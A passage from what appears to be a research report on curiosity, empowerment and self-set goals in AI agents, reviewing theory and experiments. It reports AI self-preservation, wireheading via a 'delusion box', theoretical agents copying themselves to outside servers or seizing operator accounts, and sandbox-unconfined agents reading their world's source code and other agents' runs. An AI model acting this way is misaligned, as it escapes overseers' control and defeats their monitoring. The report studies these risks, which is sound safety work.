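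Something similar happened in *Assistance via Empowerment*, a study one commenter brought up, in which a copilot helped people land a spacecraft in a computer game and received a bonus for the pilot's empowerment. The bonus helped at a moderate weight, but at a high weight the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, because a craft in the air has more possible futures than one on the ground. Cannell answers that the game is too short, and that landing would be the empowering choice if fuel were limited and the pilot had years of life after landing. The commenter replies that human empowerment is still unsafe to maximise, because the result depends on getting the horizon and the weight right.

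Another objection is that a machine could raise a person's empowerment by altering the person. Brainwashing someone to be hungrier for power would make them better at gaining resources afterwards, and it isn't clear how the formula would distinguish this from a gift. Cannell thinks it would be easier for a superhuman system to create the wealth itself. The commenter JenniferRM asks what the machine would do if someone chose to die after centuries of good life. Cannell accepts that it would prevent the death and counts this in the proposal's favour.

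Cannell's fallback is to use learned human values for the short term and empowerment for the long term, hence the "almost" in his title. This answers the complaint that empowerment would never be used, but the proposal loses much of its appeal, because the machine again needs a model of what people value. Commitments like the protester's are also often about the long term, where the machine would still pursue empowerment.

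### Assistants that stop at the decision

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Vivek Myers and co-authors train assistants to increase the influence of a person's actions on future outcomes. They measure this influence with *effective empowerment* instead of channel capacity. Effective empowerment uses the actions the person tends to take, not the distribution of actions that would maximize the person's influence, and neural networks can learn it at larger scale.

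Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, apply the idea to coding assistants. They observe that a programmer typing boilerplate has little empowerment, because the next characters are predictable and so carry little information. The assistant should write those characters and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. Their method, Empower, cuts each human-written program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate how probable the continuation is. It then trains the assistant to suggest the longest stretch after the cut whose total probability stays above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 and successive words at probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the running product is 0.9, 0.81, 0.65 and 0.19, so the suggestion ends after the third word.

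In a study with 18 programmers, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong baseline. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and the programmers accepted them 31% more often and deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. In tests with a language model simulating the programmer, it raised the success rate on hard problems by an average of 192% over an assistant trained by ordinary imitation.

These are good results for an assistant that stops at the right time, though 18 people is a small sample. They hardly test Cannell's proposal, because Empower trains the assistant to imitate text chosen with empowerment in mind and never rewards it for anyone's empowerment. The assistant doesn't plan ahead, and it controls only its next suggestion. It has no way to hoard resources for users or hover over them, and no reason to gather resources of its own.

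### Measuring a language model's own control

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) uses empowerment as a measurement rather than a reward, and estimates an agent's effective empowerment from transcripts alone. One network receives the agent's current observation and learns to pick out what the agent later saw from a set of random alternatives. A second network does the same but also receives the action the agent took. The estimate is how much knowing the action helps. The method uses language model embeddings to recognise when differently worded descriptions refer to the same situation, which simple counting cannot do.

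Song and colleagues tested their empowerment estimates on text versions of a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could calculate the true values. The estimates tracked these closely (rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94). Agents walled in by fixed boxes scored lowest, agents with an open route scored higher, and agents that could push the boxes aside scored highest. Across these games and more realistic web and tool-use tasks, agents with higher empowerment also earned more task reward on average. They propose using the measure to evaluate general capability without hand-written goals, and suggest that monitors could use unusually empowering actions to find the parts of a transcript worth checking.

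A high score shows that an agent can steer its environment, but any competent agent must be able to do that, so the score isn't evidence that the agent wants control. A low score doesn't rule out such a wish either, because effective empowerment depends on variation in the agent's actions. An agent that always does the same thing in a given state scores zero there, because its action carries no information. In the experiments, the variation came partly from giving the agents many different goals. An agent that took the same password in every run would score zero for that step, however much control the password gave it.

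## Knowledge-seeking agents and active inference

A *knowledge-seeking agent* is rewarded only for finding out how its world works, whereas an agent rewarded for empowerment is rewarded for being able to change its world. Theorists have derived much of the behaviour of an ideal knowledge-seeking agent, which nobody can do for a trained network. Some of these theorists, and later some people in the AI industry, have also proposed the pursuit of knowledge as a safe aim for advanced AI.

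### How much an observation teaches

*Information gain* measures how much an observation changes an agent's beliefs. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of ideal learning agents, sets it out for an agent that weighs several hypotheses at once. Each hypothesis $\nu$ has a weight $w(\nu)$, which is the agent's degree of belief in it, and gives each possible observation $e$ a probability $\nu(e)$. The agent's own prediction, $\xi(e)$, is the weighted average of these probabilities. When it sees $e$, the agent changes its weights by Bayes' rule, and the information gain is the fall in its uncertainty:

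$$w(\nu\mid e) = \frac{w(\nu)\,\nu(e)}{\xi(e)} \qquad\qquad \text{IG}(e) = H(w) - H(w(\cdot\mid e))$$

Here $H(w) = -\sum_\nu w(\nu)\log_2 w(\nu)$ is the entropy of the beliefs, in bits.

Suppose a machine tosses a coin, and the agent is 80% sure that the coin is fair and 20% sure that it has two heads. Its uncertainty about the coin is 0.722 bits, and the agent expects heads with probability $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6$.

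| Result | Probability | Belief that the coin is fair | Uncertainty left | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.6 | 67% | 0.918 bits | −0.196 bits |
| Tails | 0.4 | 100% | 0 bits | 0.722 bits |

The expected gain is $0.6 \times (-0.196) + 0.4 \times 0.722 = 0.171$ bits. Heads leaves the agent less certain than before, so its gain is negative by this measure. Many writers therefore use the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old beliefs, which counts any change in belief as a gain. That gives 0.070 bits for heads and 0.322 for tails, and the expected value is again 0.171. Because an agent has to choose before it sees the result, it can only compare expected values, so the two measures lead to the same choices.

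The agent can't expect to gain more than 0.722 bits of information, its initial uncertainty, however often it tosses the coin. Information gain is therefore satiable, like learning progress, but when it runs out depends on how many hypotheses the agent considers. An agent that considers every computable world may never run out of information to gain. *AIXIjs* gives the example of the hypothesis that emeralds are green until next Tuesday and blue afterwards, which nothing the agent sees before Tuesday can rule out.

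### The ideal knowledge-seeker

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) describes an agent whose only goal is to explore its whole world as well as possible, so it needs no teacher to give it rewards. Orseau placed it halfway between Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that never acts, and AIXI, the ideal reward-seeking agent.

Orseau's early knowledge-seeking agents score an observation by how improbable it was, either as $-\xi(e)$ or as $-\log_2 \xi(e)$. This works in a world without chance, because an agent that knows the rules can predict every observation. When outcomes are random, the score rewards noise, just as prediction error rewarded pressing the coin button. *AIXIjs* describes such agents as "hooked on noise".

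Orseau et al. (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, replaced surprise with information gain. They show that the resulting agent doesn't treat noise as information, and that it learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take. It also avoids actions that lead into traps it can't escape. A cell that looks the same whatever the agent does would be ideal for an agent rewarded for correct predictions, but a knowledge-seeking agent would learn nothing there and would give up everything it could have learned elsewhere.

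### The delusion box

An agent that seeks reward can get it by falsifying its own inputs, a weakness that knowledge-seeking agents may not share. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine a *delusion box* between the world and the agent's senses, which the agent can program to replace its inputs with anything it chooses. They ask what four ideal agents would do with it.

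- The reward-seeker receives its reward as part of what it observes, so it programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1 forever. If its average reward without the box is $\bar r$, it does so at the latest when its belief that the box exists passes $1/(2-\bar r)$. For an agent that averages 0.5, that is 67%.
- The goal-seeker wants to observe that it has achieved some goal, and the sooner the better. If real success takes ten steps and a convincing fake takes two, it uses the box once it gives the box a probability above $2^{2-10}$, or about 0.4%.
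- The prediction-seeker scores for correct predictions. It has the box play a sequence that it can predict perfectly, and so blinds itself.
- The knowledge-seeker has no lasting use for the box.

Suppose the knowledge-seeker does not know whether each of three locked rooms contains a lamp, which makes eight equally likely worlds. Looking into a room rules out half of the remaining worlds, so three looks leave one. If the agent instead programs the box to show it a lamp, it rules out none, because it expected to see that lamp in all eight worlds. Orseau states the general property in an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013): "knowledge cannot be faked by manipulating the environment". The echo command and the mirror that could inflate an empowerment score would not help a knowledge-seeker either, since an agent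 learns nothing from hearing its own words repeated.

Ring and Orseau present these results as arguments, not theorems. Their result about the knowledge-seeker concerns a version that already knows its environment, though they expect the learning version to behave similarly. Orseau accepts in the interview that the early agent's attachment to noise could also count as self-delusion.

The protection also depends on where the objective is computed. The ideal knowledge-seeker calculates its score from its own beliefs, so it has no signal to intercept. When engineers train a neural network for curiosity, a separate program estimates information gain and sends the result to the training algorithm as a reward. That number is as easy to fake as any other reward, and an imperfect estimate can reward the network for noise.

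### Why each agent would want to survive

Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's program. The reward-seeker with a delusion box already has the maximum reward as long as its program stays intact, so it only has to protect that program. Under fairly mild conditions, it behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is survival. It could protect itself by hiding, or by removing whatever might threaten it.

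The knowledge-seeker also avoids being rewritten, because a damaged agent can't choose informative actions. But survival alone has no value to it, so it can't just stay in the box and protect itself. It has to keep exploring, which gives it a reason to acquire whatever makes new observations possible, such as keys, instruments and access to records. The theory assumes these ideal agents have unlimited computing power, so it leaves out any drive to acquire more, although computing power is probably the resource a real knowledge-seeker would want most.

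Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. They judge an agent by whether it does what its designers specified, which the knowledge-seeking agent does. They don't ask whether people would like the result.

### Active inference: curiosity with preferences attached

*Active inference*, a theory that began in neuroscience, combines the search for information with a description of what the agent wants. The agent chooses the action $a$ with the lowest *expected free energy*:

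$$G(a) = -\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{KL}\big(q(s\mid o)\,\|\,q(s)\big)\big]}_{\text{epistemic value}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 p(o)\big]}_{\text{pragmatic value}}$$

Epistemic value is expected information gain, where $q(s)$ is the agent's belief about the hidden state of the world that the action leads to, and $q(s\mid o)$ is its belief after observing $o$. Pragmatic value depends on $p(o)$, which in this theory expresses preferences as probabilities, so the agent gives a high $p(o)$ to what it wants to observe.

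Suppose an agent can stay in a familiar corridor or go down to a cellar where it would gain 2 bits of information. The table gives $G$ for three sets of preferences.

| Preference for corridor and cellar | Corridor | Cellar, unexplored | Cellar, explored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.26 | 1.74 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.15 | 1.32 | 3.32 |

With equal preferences, the agent only seeks information. With a mild preference for the corridor, it explores the cellar once, then returns to the corridor and stays there. With a strong preference, it never enters the cellar. Preferences therefore limit how far and how long the agent explores, because epistemic value fades as the agent learns and pragmatic value doesn't.

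The limit can be exact. An agent can't gain more information than it lacks, so one with 10 bits of uncertainty will never take a step that it is sure leads to an outcome with less than 1/1,024 ($2^{-10}$) of the preference weight it gives to staying put. The limit weakens when the bad outcome is only possible. A 1% chance of an outcome with 1/1,024 of the weight counts against a step by only about 0.1 bits, so a modest discovery would outweigh it. The limit also covers only what the preferences describe. If they give the same weight to reading a public file and a stolen one, they won't deter the agent from theft.

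*Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2025) tested a version of this objective on a simulated robot with wheels and an arm. The robot had to obey commands such as "push red pillar left", and an ordinary reward for success replaced the preferences. A third term rewarded random movement. Six verbs, six colours and five shapes make 180 commands, of which the robot practised 60. On the other 120, robots with the full curiosity reward succeeded 85.1% of the time and robots without it 41%. With twice as much training, the robots without curiosity reached 80.8%, so curiosity mostly made learning faster.

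In this design, the robot's predictor learns to reduce the same quantity that its policy learns to increase, so the curiosity reward falls as the robot's world becomes familiar. The tests measured only obedience to commands, so they don't show whether the robots would keep exploring with no command and no curiosity reward.

### An agent that must try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show how thorough exploration can be fatal. They consider agents that are *asymptotically optimal*, meaning that in any computable environment their expected reward eventually gets arbitrarily close to the best achievable from their current position. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because an agent trapped at the bottom of a well can meet it by doing the best possible from there.

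The argument takes five steps, shown here for an agent that keeps passing an unmarked switch:

1. Suppose the agent presses the switch some number of times and then never again.
2. There is a computable environment that matches the real one exactly so far, but in which the next press would bring the maximum reward forever.
3. Nothing the agent has seen can tell it which of the two it is in. By never pressing again, it would miss nearly all the reward available in the second environment, which breaks the guarantee.
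4. The agent must therefore press the switch infinitely often. The same holds for every computable course of action, in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring.
5. If one of these actions has a chance of at least $\varepsilon$ of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving $n$ tries is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For $\varepsilon = 1\%$, that is 37% after 100 tries and 0.004% after 1,000.

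With probability 1, then, the agent either destroys itself or becomes unable to. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a real-world agent that can't destroy itself has lost most of its other abilities too. The proof assumes that the real environment doesn't offer near-maximal reward forever, but the result holds without that assumption for all known agents with this guarantee.

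The proof covers any event, not only destruction, so an agent of this kind will also eventually copy itself to an outside server or take over its operator's account, unless it permanently loses the chance to do so. It would do these things without any preference for having servers or accounts.

AIXI isn't guaranteed to become optimal, because it can stop exploring too early. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 1/2, and another gives 0 but may at some point start giving 1 forever. At the start, trying the uncertain action has an expected value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for the safe one, so AIXI tries it. After a failure at step 100, the chance that the action will ever give 1 is down to 1 in 103, and the expected value of another try is at most 0.455. AIXI never tries it again, so it would miss the higher reward if the action did start giving 1.

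The danger therefore comes more from the guarantee of securing the best reward than from the interest in information. Two of the doomed agents that Cohen and colleagues discuss explore by information gain, but they must keep testing every possibility to secure that reward. The 2013 knowledge-seeker has no such guarantee, and it weighs what it might learn from an action against what it would lose in a trap. The theorem also assumes an unlimited future and a guarantee that no trained network has, so it is a warning about what designers should ask for and provides little evidence about the risk from any existing curiosity bonus.

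Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor, who might be a person. The more information Mentee expects to gain, the more likely it is to hand over control. They prove that its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that it hands over control less and less often. Safe exploration therefore depends on the mentor avoiding dangerous actions.

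### Would a curious AI be safe?

When Elon Musk launched the company xAI in July 2023, he said it would try to build a "maximally curious" AI instead of programming morality into one. He argued that an AI trying to understand the universe would be on humanity's side, because a universe with people in it is more interesting than one without them.

The theory gives this argument some support. A knowledge-seeking agent avoids losing chances to learn, and people are a complicated source of information that nobody could recreate. But this is only a reason to keep people observable, whether or not they are free or well. It also doesn't protect very many people, since the ten-thousandth similar person, like the hundredth toss of the coin, teaches the agent little. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that keeping humans around isn't the most efficient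 way to satisfy curiosity. A very curious agent could learn more by using the same land and energy for something else.

Soares also disputes the assumption that a capable AI will be curious at all. An AI needs to do many of the things that curiosity makes people do, such as noticing when something surprises it and working at the puzzle until it has an explanation, but it can do them because they help with its other goals. Similarly, a robot can avoid stepping in front of a truck without any fear of death, because it has worked out that a crushed robot can't fetch the coffee. Soares thinks a capable AI will almost inevitably behave this way, but could do so without valuing discovery for its own sake.

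Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on brain-like AI, agrees that the two are separate but expects a curiosity drive anyway. He thinks people will write the reward functions of future AI systems by hand and include a term for curiosity, as they already do for hard video games, because training in a complex world won't work well without one. An agent early in training doesn't know enough to reason that exploring will be useful later. Once it does, he thinks designers could plausibly switch the term off without loss, since a clever agent can seek information just because it needs it, as a person might read a very dull book.

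He thinks the drive is harmful for alignment. In his example, an AI that finds a man in a burning house is torn between caring about him and wanting to see how people behave when they are on fire. An information-gain objective doesn't include the man's welfare. An AI that wanted only to save him would still search for every way to do so.

Soares and Byrnes disagree mainly about how engineers will train capable systems, and the history of video-game agents supports Byrnes for systems that learn from scratch. Another view is that robots need much less curiosity if a company can copy one robot's training into all the others and also learn from people's recorded mistakes. Byrnes hopes the curiosity term can be switched off, but as Turner pointed out about rewards in general, a reward of zero doesn't undo a habit that earlier rewards built.

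Some evaluators already treat a drive for knowledge as a hazard. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) lists curiosity beyond the authorised scope among five kinds of misaligned motive, and tests for it by making models choose whether to explore unknown content when doing so would reduce safety. It also counts how often a model asks for clarification of an ambiguous request. That second measure seems to capture something other than misaligned curiosity, because a careful assistant should usually ask what the user meant.

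### Scientist AI: understanding without acting

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose *Scientist AI*, a system meant to understand the world without being an agent. It combines a world model, which produces theories to explain the data it receives, with an inference machine, which answers questions by giving probabilities based on those theories. In the coin example, it would assign the two hypotheses probabilities of 80% and 20% and put the chance of heads at 60%. If asked, it could calculate that a toss would yield 0.171 bits of information on average, but it would not toss the coin.

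Hayashi and Takahashi's worry about an AI scientist driven by intellectual curiosity is about a system that acts, as are the results on knowledge-seekers. A system that only answers questions gains nothing from a key or an account, because nothing it does can lead to more observations. Bengio and colleagues suggest using such a system to help scientists form hypotheses and design experiments, to check the proposed actions of AI agents and block dangerous ones, and to help researchers build more capable AI safely.

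They think agency could still emerge, and propose several safeguards. The training objective doesn't depend on interactions with the real world, and it has a single best solution, so more computing power should bring the system closer to the right probabilities. In current systems, by contrast, they see evidence that misalignment grows with scale. To avoid self-fulfilling forecasts, people can also ask for predictions about an imaginary world in which the AI doesn't exist or has no influence.

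Suppose a bank has a 30% chance of failing, but an official forecast of 90% would start a panic that raised the chance to 90%. The expected error is 0.88 bits for a forecast of 30% and 0.47 bits for a forecast of 90%. Training that rewards accuracy on events the forecasts influence would therefore reward causing the panic, much as Krueger and colleagues' recommender could gain by shifting its users' interests.

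*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) turns the remedy into a formal condition called *consequence-invariance*. It defines a set of transformations $\sigma$ that shuffle what follows from the predictor's outputs while all else stays equal. A training objective $J$ meets the condition if

$$J(Q) = J(\sigma Q)$$

for every predictor $Q$ and every such $\sigma$, which means that training can't favour a prediction because of what it brings about. The ideal Bayesian predictor meets a matching condition, so the demand for invariance doesn't conflict with the demand for accuracy. Predictors that always give the same answer meet it too, which shows that invariance alone doesn't make a predictor useful.

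The paper's main safety theorem rests on an assumption about which predictors training will select. Some possible predictors are dangerous, and the argument that training won't single them out is that it gets no direct signal from the consequences of deployment. Training could still favour them indirectly. For example, *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that models that learn by continuing human texts may pick up human drives along with human knowledge, which could explain some misbehaviour that serves no goal a user has set. Scientist AI is meant to avoid that kind of imitation.

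Scientist AI's designers can't control what other people attach to it. A laboratory that connected it to robots, and had them carry out whichever experiment was expected to yield the most information, would have built a knowledge-seeking agent. The drive would be in the search procedure, where an engineer could find it and turn it off, but while the procedure ran, the combined system would have the usual incentives to acquire more instruments and access.

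*AI Safety*, published in September 2026, treats the predictor as one part of a larger set of controls. If an AI agent proposes to install a software patch, for example, the predictor estimates the likely consequences, and separate checks verify the result and limit what the agent can do.

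## Autotelic agents: systems that set their own goals

An *autotelic* agent (from the Greek for "self" and "end") has many goals and sets them itself, whereas a knowledge-seeking agent has the single fixed aim of learning more and uses rooms and instruments only for that. The autotelic agent sets a goal such as "stand on the key's square", tries to reach it, checks whether it has succeeded, and sets another. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes this approach from the curiosity rewards described earlier in this report, which concern prediction and knowledge. Autotelic agents earn reward for competence, meaning success at goals they have set.

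### One cycle in the maze

Colas and colleagues define a goal as a compact description, such as the coordinates of a square, paired with a function that measures progress towards it. An autotelic agent has a goal generator, a rule for choosing the next goal, a goal-conditioned policy like the one that steered Go-Explore to its target cells, and its own test of success. In simple versions, engineers write everything except the policy, while more advanced agents learn the other parts too.

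In the maze of forty squares, with its key and locked storeroom, one cycle could run like this:

1. The generator offers "stand on square $n$" for every square the agent has seen.
2. The rule scores each goal. One rule in the survey multiplies the agent's failure rate by its recent change in success rate. The square beside the entrance, with 95% success and a change of 0.02, scores 0.001. The far corner, with 40% success and a change of 0.3, scores 0.18, so the agent chooses the corner.
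3. The policy heads for the corner, takes a wrong turn and finishes on the key's square.
4. The test compares the final square with the goal and returns a reward of 0.
5. The program stores a second copy of the same run, with "stand on the key's square" as the goal and a reward of 1. This step is *hindsight relabelling*.
6. Training updates the policy on both copies, the program revises its success rates, and the maze resets for the next goal.

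Relabelling lets the agent learn from outcomes it reached by accident. After a few runs in which it reaches the key without trying to, the policy can reach the key on request. The agent has no reason to go there when the goal is somewhere else.

Whether a system counts as autotelic also depends on where one draws the agent's boundary. According to the survey, Agent57, a game-playing system whose controller chooses how much to explore, is autotelic if the controller is part of the agent. The program is the same either way, so calling it autotelic doesn't show that any of its networks has a drive.

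### Where acquisition could enter

Colas and colleagues note that designers can often make an ordinary goal-conditioned agent autotelic by having it choose its own goals instead of getting them from an engineer. The policy's training hardly changes. It still earns reward for reaching the goal it receives, whoever chose it, so a key is still only a means to that goal.

The range of goals does change, and a wide range can make it worth collecting things early. Suppose each of the 52 squares, including the storeroom's twelve, is equally likely to be the goal. An agent that learns its goal at the start and resets afterwards should fetch the key for the twelve storeroom goals and ignore it for the other forty. Suppose instead that goals arrive one after another with no reset, and training rewards the policy for using as few steps as possible overall. If the agent is passing near the key, picking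 it up now takes 6 extra steps, while coming back for it later would take 20.

With one more goal to come, the chance of needing the key is 12/52, so having it saves 4.6 steps on average and the agent should walk past. With two more to come, the chance of needing it at least once is 41%, the average saving is 8.2 steps, and the agent should take it. A policy whose only task is to reach the exit would never take it. If an agent with many goals plans across them, it collects the key before it knows what the key is for, as one would expect from the power-seeking theorems. The survey's standard loop resets the environment before each new goal, which removes the reason to collect the key early.

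The rule for choosing goals could also favour acquisition. Some rules prefer goals in rarely visited areas, and a newly opened storeroom contains many such goals. The rule is usually separate from the policy, as in MAGELLAN, where learning progress only selected the next exercise. But Colas and colleagues describe systems that train a second network to propose goals and reward it for proposals that are neither too easy nor impossible. If that network learned to favour goals that involve gaining new access, the preference would be in its weights and would last as long as the designers kept the network.

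Tools and access also enlarge the set of goals itself. Colas and colleagues point out that an agent that sets diverse goals and reliably reaches them is in effect maximising the mutual information between goals and states, the quantity behind DIAYN. DIAYN has a fixed number of skills, so extra space stops helping once every skill has room. An autotelic agent adds goals as it finds them, so its maximum keeps rising, for example from 5.32 bits with 40 reliable goals to 5.70 with 52. A reward for the size of the whole repertoire would therefore favour anything that unlocks new goals, but the standard policy gets no such reward. Most of these systems also draw their goals from the range of what they have already encountered, so a locked room would not become a goal until the agent had entered it for some other reason.

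### PowerPlay

In *POWERPLAY*, Schmidhuber (2011) had already described a system that invents its own problems without end. At each step, it searches for a new task together with a modified version of its problem solver, and accepts the pair only if it can show that

- the old solver can't do the new task;
- the modified solver can;
- the modified solver can still do every earlier task.

The search favours pairs that are short to describe and quick to check, so the system always adds roughly the simplest thing it can't yet do. At first, copying an input to the output may count as a new task, but it no longer counts once the solver can do it.

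The system could in principle keep inventing trivial tasks forever, storing each solution in an unused part of the solver. Schmidhuber answers that storage eventually runs out. The solver then has to reuse the same code for several tasks, and new tasks become harder to find, much as adults find it harder than babies to learn something completely new. The system also greedily takes the easiest step available without preparing for later ones, so it has no reason to gather anything for future use.

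It could still reward acquisition directly, because an old task with a tighter time limit counts as a new task. Schmidhuber mentions in passing that programs might be able to acquire extra processors and storage, in which case a physical clock should measure their time. Suppose a task takes ten seconds, and a modified solver that uses a second processor does it in six. "Do it within seven seconds" is then a task that the old solver fails and the new one passes, so getting the processor would count as learning a skill. Extra storage would also reduce the pressure to reuse code. Schmidhuber's second variant penalizes the solver's length and running time, but not its use of the extra processor unless the designer adds a penalty for that. He suggests that the penalty could include energy use.

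### A language model as goal-setter

PowerPlay has no way to judge which tasks people would find worth doing. In *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023) used the language model then behind ChatGPT for that judgment. Their agent, LMA3, acts in a text-only kitchen with seven ingredients, four tools and some furniture. Each episode lasts 25 steps and starts from the same arrangement.

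After each episode, the language model reads the record and describes up to ten goals that the agent achieved, whether or not the agent was pursuing them. The model also judges whether each goal was met. After 4,000 episodes, it starts proposing goals by combining two to four that the agent has already mastered. For example, it proposed putting a yellow apple and a yellow potato in the kitchen cupboard, and broke this goal down into picking up each item and then placing each one.

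LMA3 produced about 9,000 distinct goal descriptions in 10,000 episodes, though some describe the same act in different words. Colas and colleagues wrote a list of 69 goals that a person might care about, such as slicing a potato, and didn't show it to the agent. They then searched the agent's stored action sequences with a hand-written checker and found sequences that achieved 98% of these goals.

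A version without the proposals also scored 98%, and adding them made the goals only slightly more varied. Variety rose much more when the researchers swapped the eleven simple examples in the prompt for describing episodes for eleven more elaborate ones. The agent's goals therefore depended heavily on a few lines of text that people had written.

The success test was also unreliable. Compared with human labels on 100 episodes, the language model accepted 9% of failures and rejected 9% of successes. At those rates, if an agent achieves only 10 of 100 goals it attempts, the test will accept about 9 real successes and 8 false ones, so nearly half of the agent's apparent skills would be mistakes.

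LMA3 trains no neural network, so it can't show whether setting goals trains a drive to acquire. Its "policy" is a dictionary that stores the shortest known sequence of actions for each goal. The kitchen environment resets after 25 steps, so only the dictionary grows from one episode to the next.

### Agents with nothing to do

A capable language model is already trained, so researchers can leave it without a task and watch what it does. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, tried this with Qwen3-4B, a small model that could run code and list, read and write files. It could write to a file that served as its memory between runs. The researchers encouraged curiosity in the system prompt and, before each run, told the model to set itself a task.

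When left alone over many runs, the agent wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a temperature converter, and several programs to test for perfect and square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues observe that these are common exercises in the text such models learn from. The agent explored its file system only when the prompt encouraged it to, and then often got stuck rereading the same files. If it didn't record that it had finished a task, it set itself the same task next time. When a user asked for more novel tasks, it complied in the next run, but it didn't save the advice and soon lost it.

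Nachkov and colleagues report no attempt to gather resources, but their observations are qualitative, and a 4-billion-parameter model with three file tools had little to gather. The study mostly shows that the model's tendencies came from its prompt and its training data.

Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, used much stronger models and didn't ask them to set tasks. They gave the coding assistant Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, control of a body on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a ring and a rock. Each session opened with the word "Begin". Whenever the agent stopped, an automatic message told it to continue doing whatever it wanted. Every hour the island and the agent's context reset, and the agent kept only its folder of notes. One file described the agent as curious and easily bored.

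Thirteen agents each spent thirty hours there. They climbed hills, stacked towers, invented versions of basketball and bowling, and tested the island's physics. One drew a different figure with the cubes in each of 25 consecutive sessions. Eight reached the top of the Spire, the highest point. Cloos and colleagues compare this behaviour with accounts of play in animals and people, and repeated the experiment with other models and prompts:

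| Model | Agents | Hours each | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 13 | 30 | Wide range of activities, different in each agent |
| Opus 4.7, no persona file, shorter prompt | 5 | 30 | No clear difference in range |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 30 | Much narrower range, with more time spent on notes or resting |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 30 | Much narrower range |
| Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 10 | Play scores about a fifth of Opus 4.7's over the same period |

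The second row comes closest to testing for a drive in the policy. Removing the instruction to be curious made little difference, while changing the model made a large one, so much of the tendency to explore seems to come from the trained model. But the test didn't remove every prompt. The agents still received an automatic message forbidding them to stop, and their memory files still came with instructions for recording what they learned. Five agents are also a small sample.

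It is harder to tell whether the agents gathered resources. Throwing the rock hard enough creates extra cubes, and almost all thirteen agents discovered this. One wrote that "one rock + unlimited throws = unlimited blocks" and spent the next hour spelling its name with 31 cubes. That agent was making material for a project, and the hourly reset would have wiped out any stockpile. A language model labeled the agents' activities from a fixed list that has no entry for gathering, so the labels would not reveal stockpiling.

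The agents could keep only their notes, which grew steadily for thirty hours with few deletions. The instructions asked for this, but the notes also made the agents more capable. Cloos and colleagues later gave them one-hour tasks alongside newcomers with empty memories. One task was to build as many five-cube towers as possible, and building more than two required making extra cubes. Eight of the 13 experienced agents built more than two, compared with 2 of the 13 newcomers. When the researchers deleted every mention of the rock trick from one agent's notes, its average fell from six towers to two. Some notes hurt performance, though. One agent had written that placing cubes was an unreliable way to stack them, and it built taller towers once the researchers removed that claim.

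The most relevant observation for safety comes from early runs, before the researchers isolated the agents from the rest of the computer. Some agents read the source code that defined their world, some found other agents' runs and interacted with them, and some worked out that they were in an experiment. The paper doesn't report how many agents did so. These agents had no task that the access could serve, so exploring was enough to take them outside the island. The main runs were sandboxed, so they can't show whether agents would have sought more access if they could. Cloos and colleagues warn that self-direction can conflict with following instructions, and they want extra monitoring and containment while agents play.

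### Kindness as an intrinsic motive

None of these systems has a goal generator that takes account of anyone else's interests. Hewson (2024), in *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines*, argues that this becomes dangerous when developers combine intrinsic motives with training on human approval. An intrinsic motive for empowerment could lead a model to seek power while approval training taught it to appear selfless. He proposes adding an intrinsic motive for kindness, which he defines as maximising another individual's reward.

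Hewson's approach differs from Cannell's proposal to maximise people's empowerment. Hewson expects people's rewards to already include freedom and autonomy, along with everything else they value, so a kind copilot would let the pilot land. The difficulty is that the machine has to know the other person's reward.

Hewson's algorithm estimates the other person's reward by putting the model in that person's position. The model answers a message, then writes the reply it predicts the person would send. The program swaps the names in the conversation so that the model takes the person's place, calculates the reward the model would have received there, and trains the model on that reward.

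Hewson acknowledges that this assumes other people want whatever the model is intrinsically rewarded for, which he calls far from the truth. A model rewarded for novelty will treat a grieving user as someone who needs novelty. He adds that approval training probably makes the model worse at taking another person's perspective. The same network also writes both sides of the conversation, so training could raise the score by making the imagined replies more pleasing without making the model kinder to real people. The paper reports no experiments that could show how much this matters.

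A kind agent, like Cannell's altruistic one, would still have instrumental reasons to acquire things. Hewson's objective also counts only the interests of the person in the conversation, as he admits. If a user asked for a neighbour's password, the neighbour's interests would not count.

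## Voyager and agents that accumulate skills

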